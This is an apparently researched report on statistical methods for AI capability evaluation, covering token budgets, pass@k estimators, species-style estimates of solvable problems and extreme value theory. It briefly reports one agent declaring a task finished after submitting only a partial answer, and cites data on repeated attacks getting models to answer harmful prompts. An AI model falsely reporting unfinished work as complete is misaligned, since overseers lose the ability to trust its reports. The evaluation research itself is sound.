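A high share of capped failures can also occur when the budget does limit performance. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), a weak model solved 11.1% of program-repair tasks without a cap. With a cap it solved none, and all 108 of its runs hit the limit. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asked agents to turn their abilities into cheap, reusable programs, and repeated 21 runs that had stopped at 5 million tokens, this time without that limit. Some improved substantially, but many weak results had other causes. One agent submitted a partial answer and declared the task finished with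 nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found larger gains in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the company Irregular. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average.

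In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared budgets across seven benchmarks. The table shows the five with a usual published budget for comparison. The last column spreads each gain evenly over the logarithm of the budget:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
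|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Raising the budget to 10 million tokens seems to make little difference on TerminalBench only because evaluators already allow up to 7.3 million. Scores rose more per tenfold increase in budget on TerminalBench than on Humanity's Last Exam. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the highest budget, as were all ten models on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. McFadyen and colleagues call scores from such curves "budget-censored lower bounds". The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because it comes from only 12 problems and varied greatly between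 models.

McFadyen and colleagues and Seah and colleagues both used longer runs to work out results for small budgets, counting only the successes that came within the smaller budget. This assumes that an agent would take the same steps with a smaller budget. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* offers some support, since telling agents about their limit had no more effect than adding any other sentence to the prompt, but the experiment covered only small program repairs.

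### Why more tokens help in some cases and not in others

The difference is partly due to how far the evaluators raised the budget. The joint exercise doubled it once. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 percentage points per doubling. A small study could miss a gain of that size, but Model E's curve had already flattened before 1 million tokens, so the size of the budget increase probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

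The models themselves are a likely cause. According to AISI, extra budget rarely changed results until November 2025, because many agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. The joint exercise came out in January 2026, so it probably tested older models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that performance levels off at some budget for models from every period, but that this budget has grown over time. AISI also used software that summarises earlier steps when an agent's context fills up, which makes long runs more productive.

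*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that more recent models succeeded more often on Cybench when given a larger budget, so the benchmark itself did not prevent improvement. DeepSeek v4 Pro gained almost nothing, but according to the paper this does not show that it can't use more tokens, because its runs had a low cap to begin with.

Tasks also differ in how much an agent can do with extra tokens. An agent that can run code or test an attack can find its own mistakes and try again. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that this is why budgets matter more for mathematics and cybersecurity than for HealthBench, where an agent has less to check. On HealthBench, almost every run ended because the model kept repeating essentially the same answer. About a third of TerminalBench runs without feedback ended at the token limit, by far the highest share of the five benchmarks.

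The gain on Humanity's Last Exam comes partly from repeated guessing. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers in one run and gave credit if any was correct. The average gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they did not. A user who had to choose one answer without knowing which was correct would benefit less.

### Long tasks reach the limit first

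Agents need more tokens for longer tasks. For each of 289 tasks, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. One-minute tasks needed thousands of tokens, and hour-long tasks needed millions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's simulated network attack The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

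Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that successful attempts at the same task tend to need similar numbers of tokens on a logarithmic scale. Success on each task therefore rises over a fairly narrow range of budgets. This range differs between tasks, which helps to explain why average success can rise smoothly as the budget grows.

Capped attempts at a single task can give poor forecasts of success with a larger budget. Suppose an agent typically needs 10 million tokens to succeed, and two-thirds of its successes would use between 5 and 20 million. If the logarithms of the token counts are normally distributed, fewer than one attempt in 2,000 will succeed within 1 million tokens, but 84% will succeed within 20 million. Ten attempts capped at 1 million would almost certainly all fail, and the estimated constant hazard would be zero.

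When AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, the estimated 80% time horizon of the leading models on its cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in horizons was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

However, a higher limit brings back the problem of the test ceiling. In May 2026, AISI explained that without the 2.5-million-token cap, the models it tested succeeded so often that it could not calculate their horizons. Results under the cap understated what the models could do, but they stayed in a range where the tasks could be used to distinguish the models. The 14-hour estimate comes from a suite with few tasks long enough to check it.

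### Predicting long runs from short ones

AISI lists predicting high-budget results from low-budget runs as an open problem. Extending a straight-line fit of success against the logarithm of the budget may overestimate those results. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave agents between 100,000 and 100 million tokens on four benchmarks. The agents' solutions kept improving, but at large budgets each tenfold increase brought a smaller gain. A success rate also cannot exceed 100%, and it may level off well below that. METR (2026) notes that a score at one fixed budget is enough for most purposes if results reliably level off at a fairly low budget, which evaluators can check only by testing at larger budgets.

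Early progress in a single run is a poor predictor of later progress. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether AI models could forecast the progress of research agents from the first 5% to 20% of the agents' budgets. No forecaster beat the assumption that the agent's best score so far would never improve. Progress came in sudden steps separated by long flat stretches, and the forecasters predicted gains that did not occur.

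Several runs of the same task were more useful. The models could partly predict from them which tasks had the most room for improvement, and the predicted order became more accurate as the number of runs rose from two to eight. Evaluators who can't extend every capped run could use such forecasts to choose which tasks to give a larger budget.

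## What do repeated attempts reveal about problems a model has not yet solved?

Suppose a model fails all 100 independent attempts at a problem. If its success rate per attempt is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 2.95%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3%. In general, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

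If we know only that a model's success rate per attempt, p, is below 3%, its chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts could be anywhere from zero to nearly 100%. The chance is nearly 100% if p is 0.1%, 63% if p is 0.01%, 1% if p is one in a million, and zero if the model can't solve the problem at all. A model with any of these rates would have at least a 90% chance of failing all of the first 100 attempts.

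*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the number of consecutive failures needed to conclude with 95% confidence that p, the model's chance of solving the problem on a single attempt, is below a tolerance ε. The number is log(0.05)/log(1 − ε), rounded up, which is 299 for a tolerance of 1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%, but no number of failures can show that p is exactly zero.

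### Predicting success over many attempts

The probability of at least one success in k attempts is called pass@k. For a single problem with success rate p, it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts, an evaluator could put c/n in place of p, but the result would be too low on average. The standard estimator, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces to OpenAI's paper on its Codex model, removes this bias:

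$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The pass@k estimator is the share of all possible groups of k attempts, chosen from the n made, that include at least one success. Two successes in ten attempts give a pass@5 of 78%, whereas assuming a 20% chance of success on each attempt would give 67%. The estimator works only for k up to n, and it gives zero for any problem the model did not solve in those n attempts.

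Predictions for larger k require a model of how success rates vary between problems. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. The number of successes on each problem then follows a beta-binomial distribution:

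$$P(c \mid n) = \binom{n}{c}\frac{B(c+\alpha,\; n-c+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{B(\alpha,\; \beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where B is the beta function and pass@k is now the average over all problems. Analysts choose the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. An unsolved problem enters the likelihood as n failures, which are compatible with many low success rates, instead of as a rate of zero.

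When the number of attempts, k, is large, the share of problems left unsolved depends almost entirely on how many have success rates close to zero. A problem with a success rate of 1% is almost certain to be solved within 1,000 attempts, but one with a rate of 0.01% has a 90% chance of remaining unsolved. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why average results on whole benchmarks often improve slowly, following a power law, even though the chance of failing every attempt at any single problem shrinks exponentially. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the unsolved share falls in proportion to k⁻ᵇ at large k if and only if the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. Ten times as many attempts would then leave a tenth as many problems unsolved if b is 1, but 63% as many if b is 0.2.

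This is also why predictions can go wrong. Suppose a model solves 10% of a benchmark on the first attempt and 34% within ten attempts. Its success rates might follow a beta distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 1.8, so that every problem is solvable eventually. Or 54% of the problems might be impossible for it, with the rates on the others following a beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 3.6. The predictions are:

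| Attempts per problem | Every problem solvable | 54% impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 34% | 34% |
| 100 | 57% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 83% | 46% |

The two predictions differ by at most one percentage point for up to ten attempts, so ten attempts at each problem would not reliably distinguish them, even with 128 problems.

### How well the predictions held

Schaeffer and colleagues used earlier data from two sets of experiments. In the first, Pythia, a family of small open models, attempted 128 mathematics problems. In the second, attacks tried to get leading models to answer 159 harmful prompts. In most cases, the success rates clustered near zero in the way the theorem requires. Llama 3 8B was the exception. The attacks on it eventually succeeded on every prompt, it had no cluster of near-zero rates, and its average success rate rose faster than a power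 law with more attempts.

One method fits the distribution of success rates by counting the problems with no successes in n attempts and requiring the fitted curve to put the same share of problems between 0 and 1/n. In effect, this treats those problems' success rates as interval-censored. In tests on simulated data, the method's error in estimating the exponent b was about a tenth of the error from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the results.

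Kazdan and colleagues had 10,000 attempts at each of more than 100 problems in programming, mathematics and attacks on models. They predicted pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000 from much smaller samples and compared the predictions with the real results. The beta-binomial predictions were the most accurate across the models and datasets. Straight-line fits often predicted success rates above 100%, and the method of Schaeffer and colleagues underestimated pass@k at large k.

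Part of the improvement may come from how Kazdan and colleagues divided their attempts among problems. They always tried the problem with the fewest successes so far, since more attempts at easy problems add little information about success rates near zero. In one simulation with 64 problems and only 256 attempts, the typical error for pass@1,000 was 0.2 percentage points with this rule and 0.4 when every problem got the same number of attempts. But this test was very easy, because the simulated success rates really did follow a beta distribution and the correct answer was about 99.9%.

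The method's accuracy beyond 10,000 attempts is unknown. Even with unlimited data, it would converge on the prediction of the best-fitting beta distribution, which may not be the true value. Kazdan and colleagues also simulated a benchmark on which the model solves half the problems on 30% of attempts and never solves the rest. True pass@k levels off at 50%, but the estimate was too high when the unsolvable problems received too few attempts.

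### Lucky guesses and correlated attempts

A success in many attempts may also be a guess. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that pass@k approaches 100% whenever the chance of a correct answer is above zero, whether it comes from ability or luck. The effect is largest on multiple-choice tests. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) uses a simple model in which an AI knows the answers to a share K of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If c is the chance of guessing correctly, its accuracy is

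$$a = K + (1-K)c$$

If a model scores 70% on four-option questions and guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, it knows the answers to 60% of the questions, and one in seven of its correct answers is a lucky guess. With ten attempts per question and a fresh guess each time, it would get at least one correct answer on 98% of the questions while still knowing only 60%.

*INFUSER* (2026) therefore leaves out pure multiple-choice tests when it compares pass@k curves, and mainly uses mathematics problems with open answers. Guessing is less likely to succeed on these problems, but it still can. Answers on the AIME, one of the mathematics tests it uses, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 12% of the problems within 128 attempts.

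Repeated attempts can also be less informative than their number suggests. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts ten times each, and each prompt either always works or never does. If all hundred attempts fail, they provide only as much evidence as ten, and the upper limit on the share of prompts that work is 26% instead of 3%. Estimates from separate attempts could also be much too low for a model that learns from earlier attempts, for example by reading error messages and repairing its code. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such methods because the success rate changes as the model learns.

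### Counting solvable problems like species

Ecologists who survey an area several times want to know how many species they have missed. An evaluator can ask the same question about a benchmark by treating each problem as a species and each run as a survey. Species seen only once or twice are the most informative, because they could easily have been missed.

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new species. If f₁ species have appeared exactly once in n observations, the estimate is f₁/n. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a bound on its error that holds for any number of species. With 95% confidence, the error is at most about 16 percentage points for 1,000 independent observations and 1.6 points for 100,000. Even when the chance of seeing a new species is small, thousands of very rare ones could remain unseen.

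The statistician Anne Chao's estimators give a lower bound on the number of species. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) explains the difference between them. Chao1 needs observations of one species at a time, while Chao2 allows each survey to find several species and counts each at most once per survey. Chao2 therefore suits benchmark runs:

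$$\hat S = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{m-1}{m}\,\frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2}$$

Here m is the number of runs, S_obs is the number of problems solved at least once, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers solved exactly once and exactly twice. Suppose a model solves 57 problems in eight runs, ten of them once and six of them twice. The estimate is 57 + (7/8)(100/12), or about 64. It could easily have been different. If one of the problems solved twice had been solved only once, the estimate would be about 68.

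The formula is exact, apart from sampling error, if the model has the same success rate on every solvable problem. If some problems are harder than others, the formula underestimates the expected number missed. So 64 is a lower bound, and it does not rule out a large number of problems with very low success rates. *Knowing when to stop* (2025), which applies the method to catalogues of Gregorian chant, prefers Chao's estimators because, as lower bounds, they are unlikely to exaggerate what further cataloguing would find.

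To estimate how many new species a larger sample would reveal, ecologists can use the Good–Toulmin formula. For t times as many further observations, it predicts

$$U(t) = t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - \dots$$

where fₛ is the number of species seen exactly s times. This works for t up to 1. Beyond that, the powers of t magnify the random errors in the counts. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, showed that smoothing the formula extends its range to values of t proportional to log n, and that no method can do better without further assumptions. Since the logarithm grows slowly, squaring the sample size only doubles the range.

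*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) goes further by assuming that the frequencies of rare species follow a power law. It multiplies the number of species seen so far by (1 + t)^α, where α is estimated as the share of those species seen exactly once. As a rough illustration, this would predict 85 solved problems after 80 runs in the example above. The predicted count has no upper limit, so it would still be 85 if the benchmark had only 75 problems.

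### Absent, or present but missed

Occupancy models, which MacKenzie and colleagues introduced in 2002, address the same difficulty for a single species at many sites. If surveyors never hear a frog at a pond, the frog may be absent, or it may have been silent during their visits. Let ψ be the share of sites where the species is present and p the chance of detecting it there on one visit. For m visits, the likelihood contributions are

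$$\psi\,p^{d}(1-p)^{m-d} \quad (d \ge 1), \qquad \psi(1-p)^m + (1-\psi) \quad (d = 0)$$

where d is the number of visits on which surveyors detected the species. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems at least once in five runs, and succeeds 30% of the time on problems it can solve. It would miss 17% of those problems in all five runs, so about 60 are solvable.

The likelihood has the same structure as a cure model's, with problems the AI can't solve in place of patients who never relapse. If p varies between problems, the estimate of ψ depends on the assumed distribution of p, as in the earlier table of predictions. The closest counterpart in AI evaluation is a version of the beta-binomial model that allows some problems to have a success rate of exactly zero, which Kazdan and colleagues tested in an appendix.

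It is less obvious what should count as a repeated visit. Running the same model again with the same prompt and tools is like returning to a pond at noon each day, which can reveal a frog that calls occasionally but not one that calls only at night. Trying other prompts, tools or token budgets covers more conditions, and may show that the model can solve a problem that seemed impossible under the first setup. Running a different model does not count as a repeated visit, because its success does not show that the first model could have succeeded.

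Ordinary occupancy models also assume that surveyors never report a species that isn't there. Lucky guesses and lenient grading break that assumption. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) deals with a related problem in safety testing, how to limit the probability that a system will fail in a way evaluators have not yet seen. Its method allows for some wrong labels but requires an evaluation process that can eventually discover every kind of failure.

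### How many theorems a model knows

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied the smoothed Good–Toulmin formula to language models. They asked each model 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems, checked the names against reference sites and counted how often each theorem appeared. They then estimated how many theorems not yet named would appear if they asked 100 times as many questions.

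GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but GPT-4o had the higher estimated total, at 1,189 compared with 1,064. When Li and colleagues hid part of the data, the method accurately predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained. That test covered values of t only up to 3, while the published totals use t = 100, which is also well above the logarithm of their 600,000 requested answers, about 13.

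Li and colleagues chose t = 100 because the estimates levelled off at around t = 80. But their formula counts only theorems that appear no more than a set number of times, and they set that limit between six and ten. With such a limit, the estimates level off at large t whatever the data, so the levelling off is not evidence that the models had few theorems left to name.

Some of the totals are hard to interpret as measures of knowledge. The estimated total is 201 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1,331 for a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters. Claude's low total is more likely to come from repeating the same famous theorems than from a lack of knowledge. The method estimates how varied a model's answers are under a particular prompt and sampling method, and Li and colleagues found that changing either affected the totals. They also acknowledge that a model can name a theorem without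 understanding it.

These counts depend on what qualifies as a separate item. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped model outputs by how many words they shared. Under a strict standard for treating two outputs as the same, almost every output was new and the total seemed unlimited. This difficulty doesn't arise with benchmarks, because their problems are already separate.

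### How much of FrontierMath was within reach

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) estimated how many problems the models of that time could solve if they had unlimited attempts. It covered 290 private problems from FrontierMath's first three tiers. Lucky guesses were unlikely because the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions. The table shows the share of problems that two models solved at least once, with the gain from each doubling:

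| Runs | GPT-5 | Gain (points) | ChatGPT Agent | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

In the 127 runs that Epoch had collected, 57% of the problems were solved by at least one model. Epoch noticed that each gain was about one point smaller than the last, and extrapolated that GPT-5 would add 1 point and ChatGPT Agent 6. It allowed another 6 points for all the other models combined, which gave a limit of 70%. Epoch described this as guesswork, though it was cautious in assuming that none of the extra problems would overlap.

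The limit depends heavily on the assumed pattern. ChatGPT Agent's gains also fit a pattern in which each gain is about 17% smaller than the last. Continuing that pattern would add 20 points instead of 6. The same approach would add 4 points for GPT-5, bringing the total to 81% before allowing for other models. The gains observed so far don't show which pattern is right.

As a check, Epoch chose ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed. This is strong evidence against success rates of around 1% on most of the unsolved problems, but weak evidence against much lower rates. Epoch gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which GPT-5 gets right half the time. GPT-5 would solve this problem in about 0.1% of attempts, and Epoch would still count it as within reach. If all ten problems were like this, GPT-5 would have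 a 38% chance of failing all 1,000 attempts.

The models mostly solved the same problems. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other group of runs solved. ChatGPT Agent added 14, probably because it was the only model that could search the web. More attempts with the same tools would have helped much less than adding web search.

Epoch allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced an update that addressed errors in 42% of problems. Not every error makes a problem unsolvable, but the allowance was probably too small. The estimate applied only to the models of October 2025, so it does not conflict with the 98% score that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports for a newer model on FrontierMath's harder fourth tier.

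### The best of many models

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, estimated what users could achieve by choosing the best of 21 models for every question. They ran each model ten times on 16 benchmarks. Picking the model with the most successes on each question would overstate what users could achieve, because some of those successes are luck. If all 21 models had a 50% chance of solving a question, the one with the most successes would on average solve it in 79% of its ten attempts. Extreme value theory describes how such maxima behave.

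To remove the bias, Fowler and colleagues calculated the result for different numbers of attempts per model and extrapolated to an unlimited number, much as METR's SIMEX analysis extrapolated to zero noise. Their simulations suggested that the simplest version of this method needs about 50 attempts. They had only ten, so they used a more flexible curve and compared it with a separate statistical model. The correction was small on most benchmarks and largest on BigCodeBench, where it lowered the estimate from 53.6% to 49.1%.

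After the correction, choosing the best model for each question reduced errors by an average of 54% compared with the best single model on each benchmark. Average accuracy rose only from 82.4% to 88.8%, because the largest percentage reductions in errors were on benchmarks where the best model already made few errors.

The 82% in the paper's subtitle, *Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance*, comes from a much more generous test, in which each of the 21 models answers every question ten times and a free, perfect judge picks a correct answer if any of the 210 is correct. This eliminates 82% of the best single model's errors. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, accuracy reached 100% with one answer from each model. Twenty-one random guesses would include the right answer 99.8% of the time, so that result is almost no evidence of ability.

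Accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 41% to 74%. This gain is more informative, since random guessing helps little with the benchmark's command-line tasks. However, the cost per task rose from $2.61 to about $123, and a user would still need a reliable way to recognise the successful attempt.

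## Can extreme value theory find an upper limit to capability?

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest and smallest values in a sample. Engineers use it to plan for floods higher than any on record, and insurers use it to set premiums for rare disasters. Under some conditions it can also estimate a distribution's endpoint, the largest value the distribution can produce. For one AI model's results, the endpoint would be a capability ceiling. Researchers tried to estimate an endpoint for AI accuracy but had to abandon the attempt. The theory has worked better for forecasting rare outputs.

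### Two limit theorems

Suppose we draw n values independently from the same distribution and keep the largest, Mₙ. As n grows, Mₙ approaches the endpoint, or rises without limit if there isn't one. To get a stable distribution, statisticians subtract a constant bₙ from the maximum and divide by another constant aₙ. Henriques-Rodrigues, Gomes and Pestana (2011), in *Statistics of Extremes in Athletics*, explain that if the rescaled maximum settles into any distribution other than a single point, then with suitable constants it must be a generalized extreme value distribution:

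$$P\left(\frac{M_n-b_n}{a_n}\le x\right)\to \exp\left(-(1+\xi x)^{-1/\xi}\right), \qquad 1+\xi x>0$$

The shape parameter ξ (xi) determines how quickly the probability of very large values falls. When ξ is 0, the right-hand side becomes exp(−exp(−x)), the Gumbel distribution. Analysts usually divide their data into blocks, such as years, and fit this distribution to the largest value in each block.

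Keeping only one value per block wastes the other large ones. The alternative is to use every value above a high threshold u. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Is there a cap on longevity?*, give the condition for this. The distribution must be continuous, and the amounts by which values exceed u must, after rescaling, settle into a stable distribution as u rises towards the endpoint. For a high enough threshold, they then approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

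$$P(X-u>t \mid X>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi t}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here σ is a scale parameter and ξ is the same shape parameter as before. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp(−t/σ), an exponential distribution.

Neither theorem specifies how large the blocks or how high the threshold must be. If the threshold is too low, the data include ordinary values that don't follow the formula, and if it is too high, too few values are left to analyse. Analysts can partly check their choice by raising the threshold. If the formula already holds, raising the threshold by v leaves ξ unchanged and changes the scale from σ to σ + ξv.

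### How the shape determines the endpoint

If ξ is negative, the generalized Pareto distribution ends at u − σ/ξ. Suppose that scores on a test marked from 0 to 100 have a threshold of 60 and a scale of 5. The table shows what three values of ξ imply for 100 scores above the threshold:

| Shape ξ | Endpoint | Expected scores above 70 | Expected scores above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 80 | 6 | 0.4 |
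| −0.10 | 110 | 11 | 3 |
| 0 | none | 14 | 5 |

A few scores therefore make the difference between a limit of 80 and no limit. The test cannot record a score as high as the endpoint of 110. If the true shape is −0.10, its standard error with 100 scores above the threshold is about 0.09, so a typical 95% confidence interval would run from −0.28 to 0.08 and include all three shapes. Ruling out ξ = 0 would take more than 300 scores above the threshold, or over 6,000 scores in total if the threshold is set at the top 5%.

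High quantiles are easier to estimate than endpoints. Under the three shapes, only one in 1,000 of the scores above 60 would exceed 76, 85 or 95, respectively. That range is still wide, but all three values are finite.

### The fastest possible 100 metres

Athletics provides thousands of accurate measurements. Analysts convert running times to speeds so that the best result is the largest value. *Records in Athletics Through Extreme-Value Theory* (Einmahl and Magnus, 2008) estimated the best possible results in 28 events. It used the top performances of many athletes, whereas most earlier forecasts extended the trend in world records. Two later studies of the 100 metres, *Ultimate 100m world records through extreme-value theory* (2011) and *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records* (Einmahl and He, 2025), used newer data and refined the method.

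| Estimate | Data | Limit for men | Limit for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Personal bests of 970 men and 578 women | 9.29 s | 10.11 s |
| 2011 | Personal bests from 1991 to June 2008 | 9.51 s | 10.33 s |
| 2025 | 25,244 times by 5,618 men and 11,654 times by 2,528 women, 1991 to 2023 | 9.56 s | 10.34 s |

The men's world record was 9.77 seconds when Tilburg University announced the earliest of these estimates. Usain Bolt lowered it to 9.58 in 2009 without breaking either of the first two limits. This is some evidence for the method, although the estimated limit for men has moved by 0.27 seconds, more than the record did.

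Einmahl and He estimated shapes of about −0.20 for men and −0.17 for women. Their 95% lower bounds for the limits were 9.49 seconds for men and 10.20 seconds for women. The method performs well here partly because they had a lot of data and partly because they dealt with two violations of the standard assumptions. First, times are recorded in hundredths of a second, so they spread tied times evenly over the rounding interval. Second, athletes differ in ability, so their times don't all come from one distribution. Einmahl and He measured these differences using up to five yearly bests per athlete, and defined the ultimate record as the lowest of the athletes' individual limits. Allowing for the differences reduced the variance of the estimates by about 35%.

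The estimate for the men's marathon did less well. According to Tilburg University's announcement, men could improve on the record, then 2:04:55, by at most 49 seconds, which put the limit at 2:04:06. Haile Gebrselassie ran 2:03:59 in September 2008, and Kelvin Kiptum ran 2:00:35 in 2023. Einmahl and Magnus meant their limits to apply only with the knowledge, equipment and drug laws of the time, and better shoes probably explain some of the later improvement. But Gebrselassie broke the limit in the same year the article appeared, so the estimate may have been too slow even for the conditions of the time.

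### The longest possible life

In 2016 Dong, Milholland and Vijg argued in *Nature* that the human lifespan has a fixed limit. Part of their evidence was that the highest age at death reported each year had stopped rising in the mid-1990s. Rootzén and Zholud (2017), in *Human life is unlimited*, traced this to the way the data had been combined. Records from England and Wales, France, Japan and the United States covered different years, so the number of recorded deaths after age 110 varied from 0 to 42 a year. The highest age tends to be lower when there are fewer records, so it can appear to decline even if survival after 110 has not changed. For example, if remaining life after 110 has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.35 years, the oldest of 42 people will die at 115.8 on average and the oldest of 10 at 114.0.

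Newman, Easteal and colleagues (2017), in *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, also criticised the varying sample sizes. They found age-dependent rounding errors and a mistake in how Dong and colleagues handled zeros when taking logarithms. After correcting these problems, they concluded that the limit of human survival had risen over time.

The records were also truncated. A typical national file contained people who died after age 110 within a certain period, such as 1980 to 1999. Someone who turned 110 in 1998 appears only if they died within two years, so the file misses the longest lives of the most recent group. People who turned 110 before 1980 appear only if they lived until then, which favours long lives at the other end. To correct for both effects, Rootzén and Zholud divided each person's likelihood contribution by the probability of dying within the period:

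$$\frac{f(x)}{F(e-t)-F(b-t)}$$

where x is the time lived after 110, t is the date of the 110th birthday, and b and e are the start and end of the period. F(b − t) is zero for anyone who turned 110 after the period began.

Ignoring the truncation produced a false lifespan limit of 116.0 years for Japan. For France, the same mistake made the risk of death seem to fall with age. After correction, the data from both countries fitted a constant risk of death after age 110, with about a 47% chance of surviving each further year.

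For all 566 people in the data, the estimated shape was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.06. If the average remaining life at 110 is 1.34 years, a shape of −0.03 puts the limit at about 156 years, and a shape of −0.12 puts it at about 122.5, roughly the age at which Jeanne Calment, the oldest person on record, died. A positive shape means there is no limit. Rootzén and Zholud conclude that no finite limit exists, but this interval doesn't rule one out. Belzile and colleagues are more cautious. Their best estimates usually indicated no limit, but their 95% intervals included limits as low as about 130 years.

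Some apparent limits came from low thresholds. *Human mortality at extreme age* (2020) describes a Dutch study that found a finite limit to lifespan, using data on about 285,000 people who died at 92 or older. Of these, 97% had died by the age of 101. Belzile and colleagues reanalysed the Dutch records, correcting for truncation, which the original study had not done. The estimated shape parameter still rose steadily as they raised the threshold, which shows that the lower thresholds were too low.

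The Gompertz model, a standard model of ageing, shows why. In it, the risk of death grows exponentially with age, but no age is impossible to reach. Suppose the risk doubles every eight years. The generalized Pareto curve that best matches the model just above any threshold then ends about 11.5 years above that threshold, at 106.5 for a threshold of 95 and 116.5 for a threshold of 105. An analyst who used only one threshold could easily mistake that endpoint for a biological limit.

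Rootzén and Zholud could forecast future records without knowing whether a limit exists. They predicted that the greatest age reached in western Europe, North America and Japan from 2018 to 2042 would probably be between 119 and 128. Most successful uses of extreme value theory on AI also involve this kind of forecast.

### Forecasting a model's rarest outputs

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries before millions of people use it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small test to forecast the largest risks among a much larger set of queries. For each query in the test, they measured the probability, p, that the model produces a particular unwanted output. They could measure p even if the model never produced that output during testing, because the model assigns a probability to every possible text.

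Jones and colleagues converted each probability to a score ψ and assumed that the highest scores have a Gumbel-type tail:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p), \qquad \log P(\text{score}>\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

They fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. The line implies that −log p, where p is a query's original probability, shrinks by a constant factor for the riskiest queries each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. In base 10, −log p has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, one query in 10,000 will have a probability above 0.2%, and one in 100,000 a probability above 1.7%.

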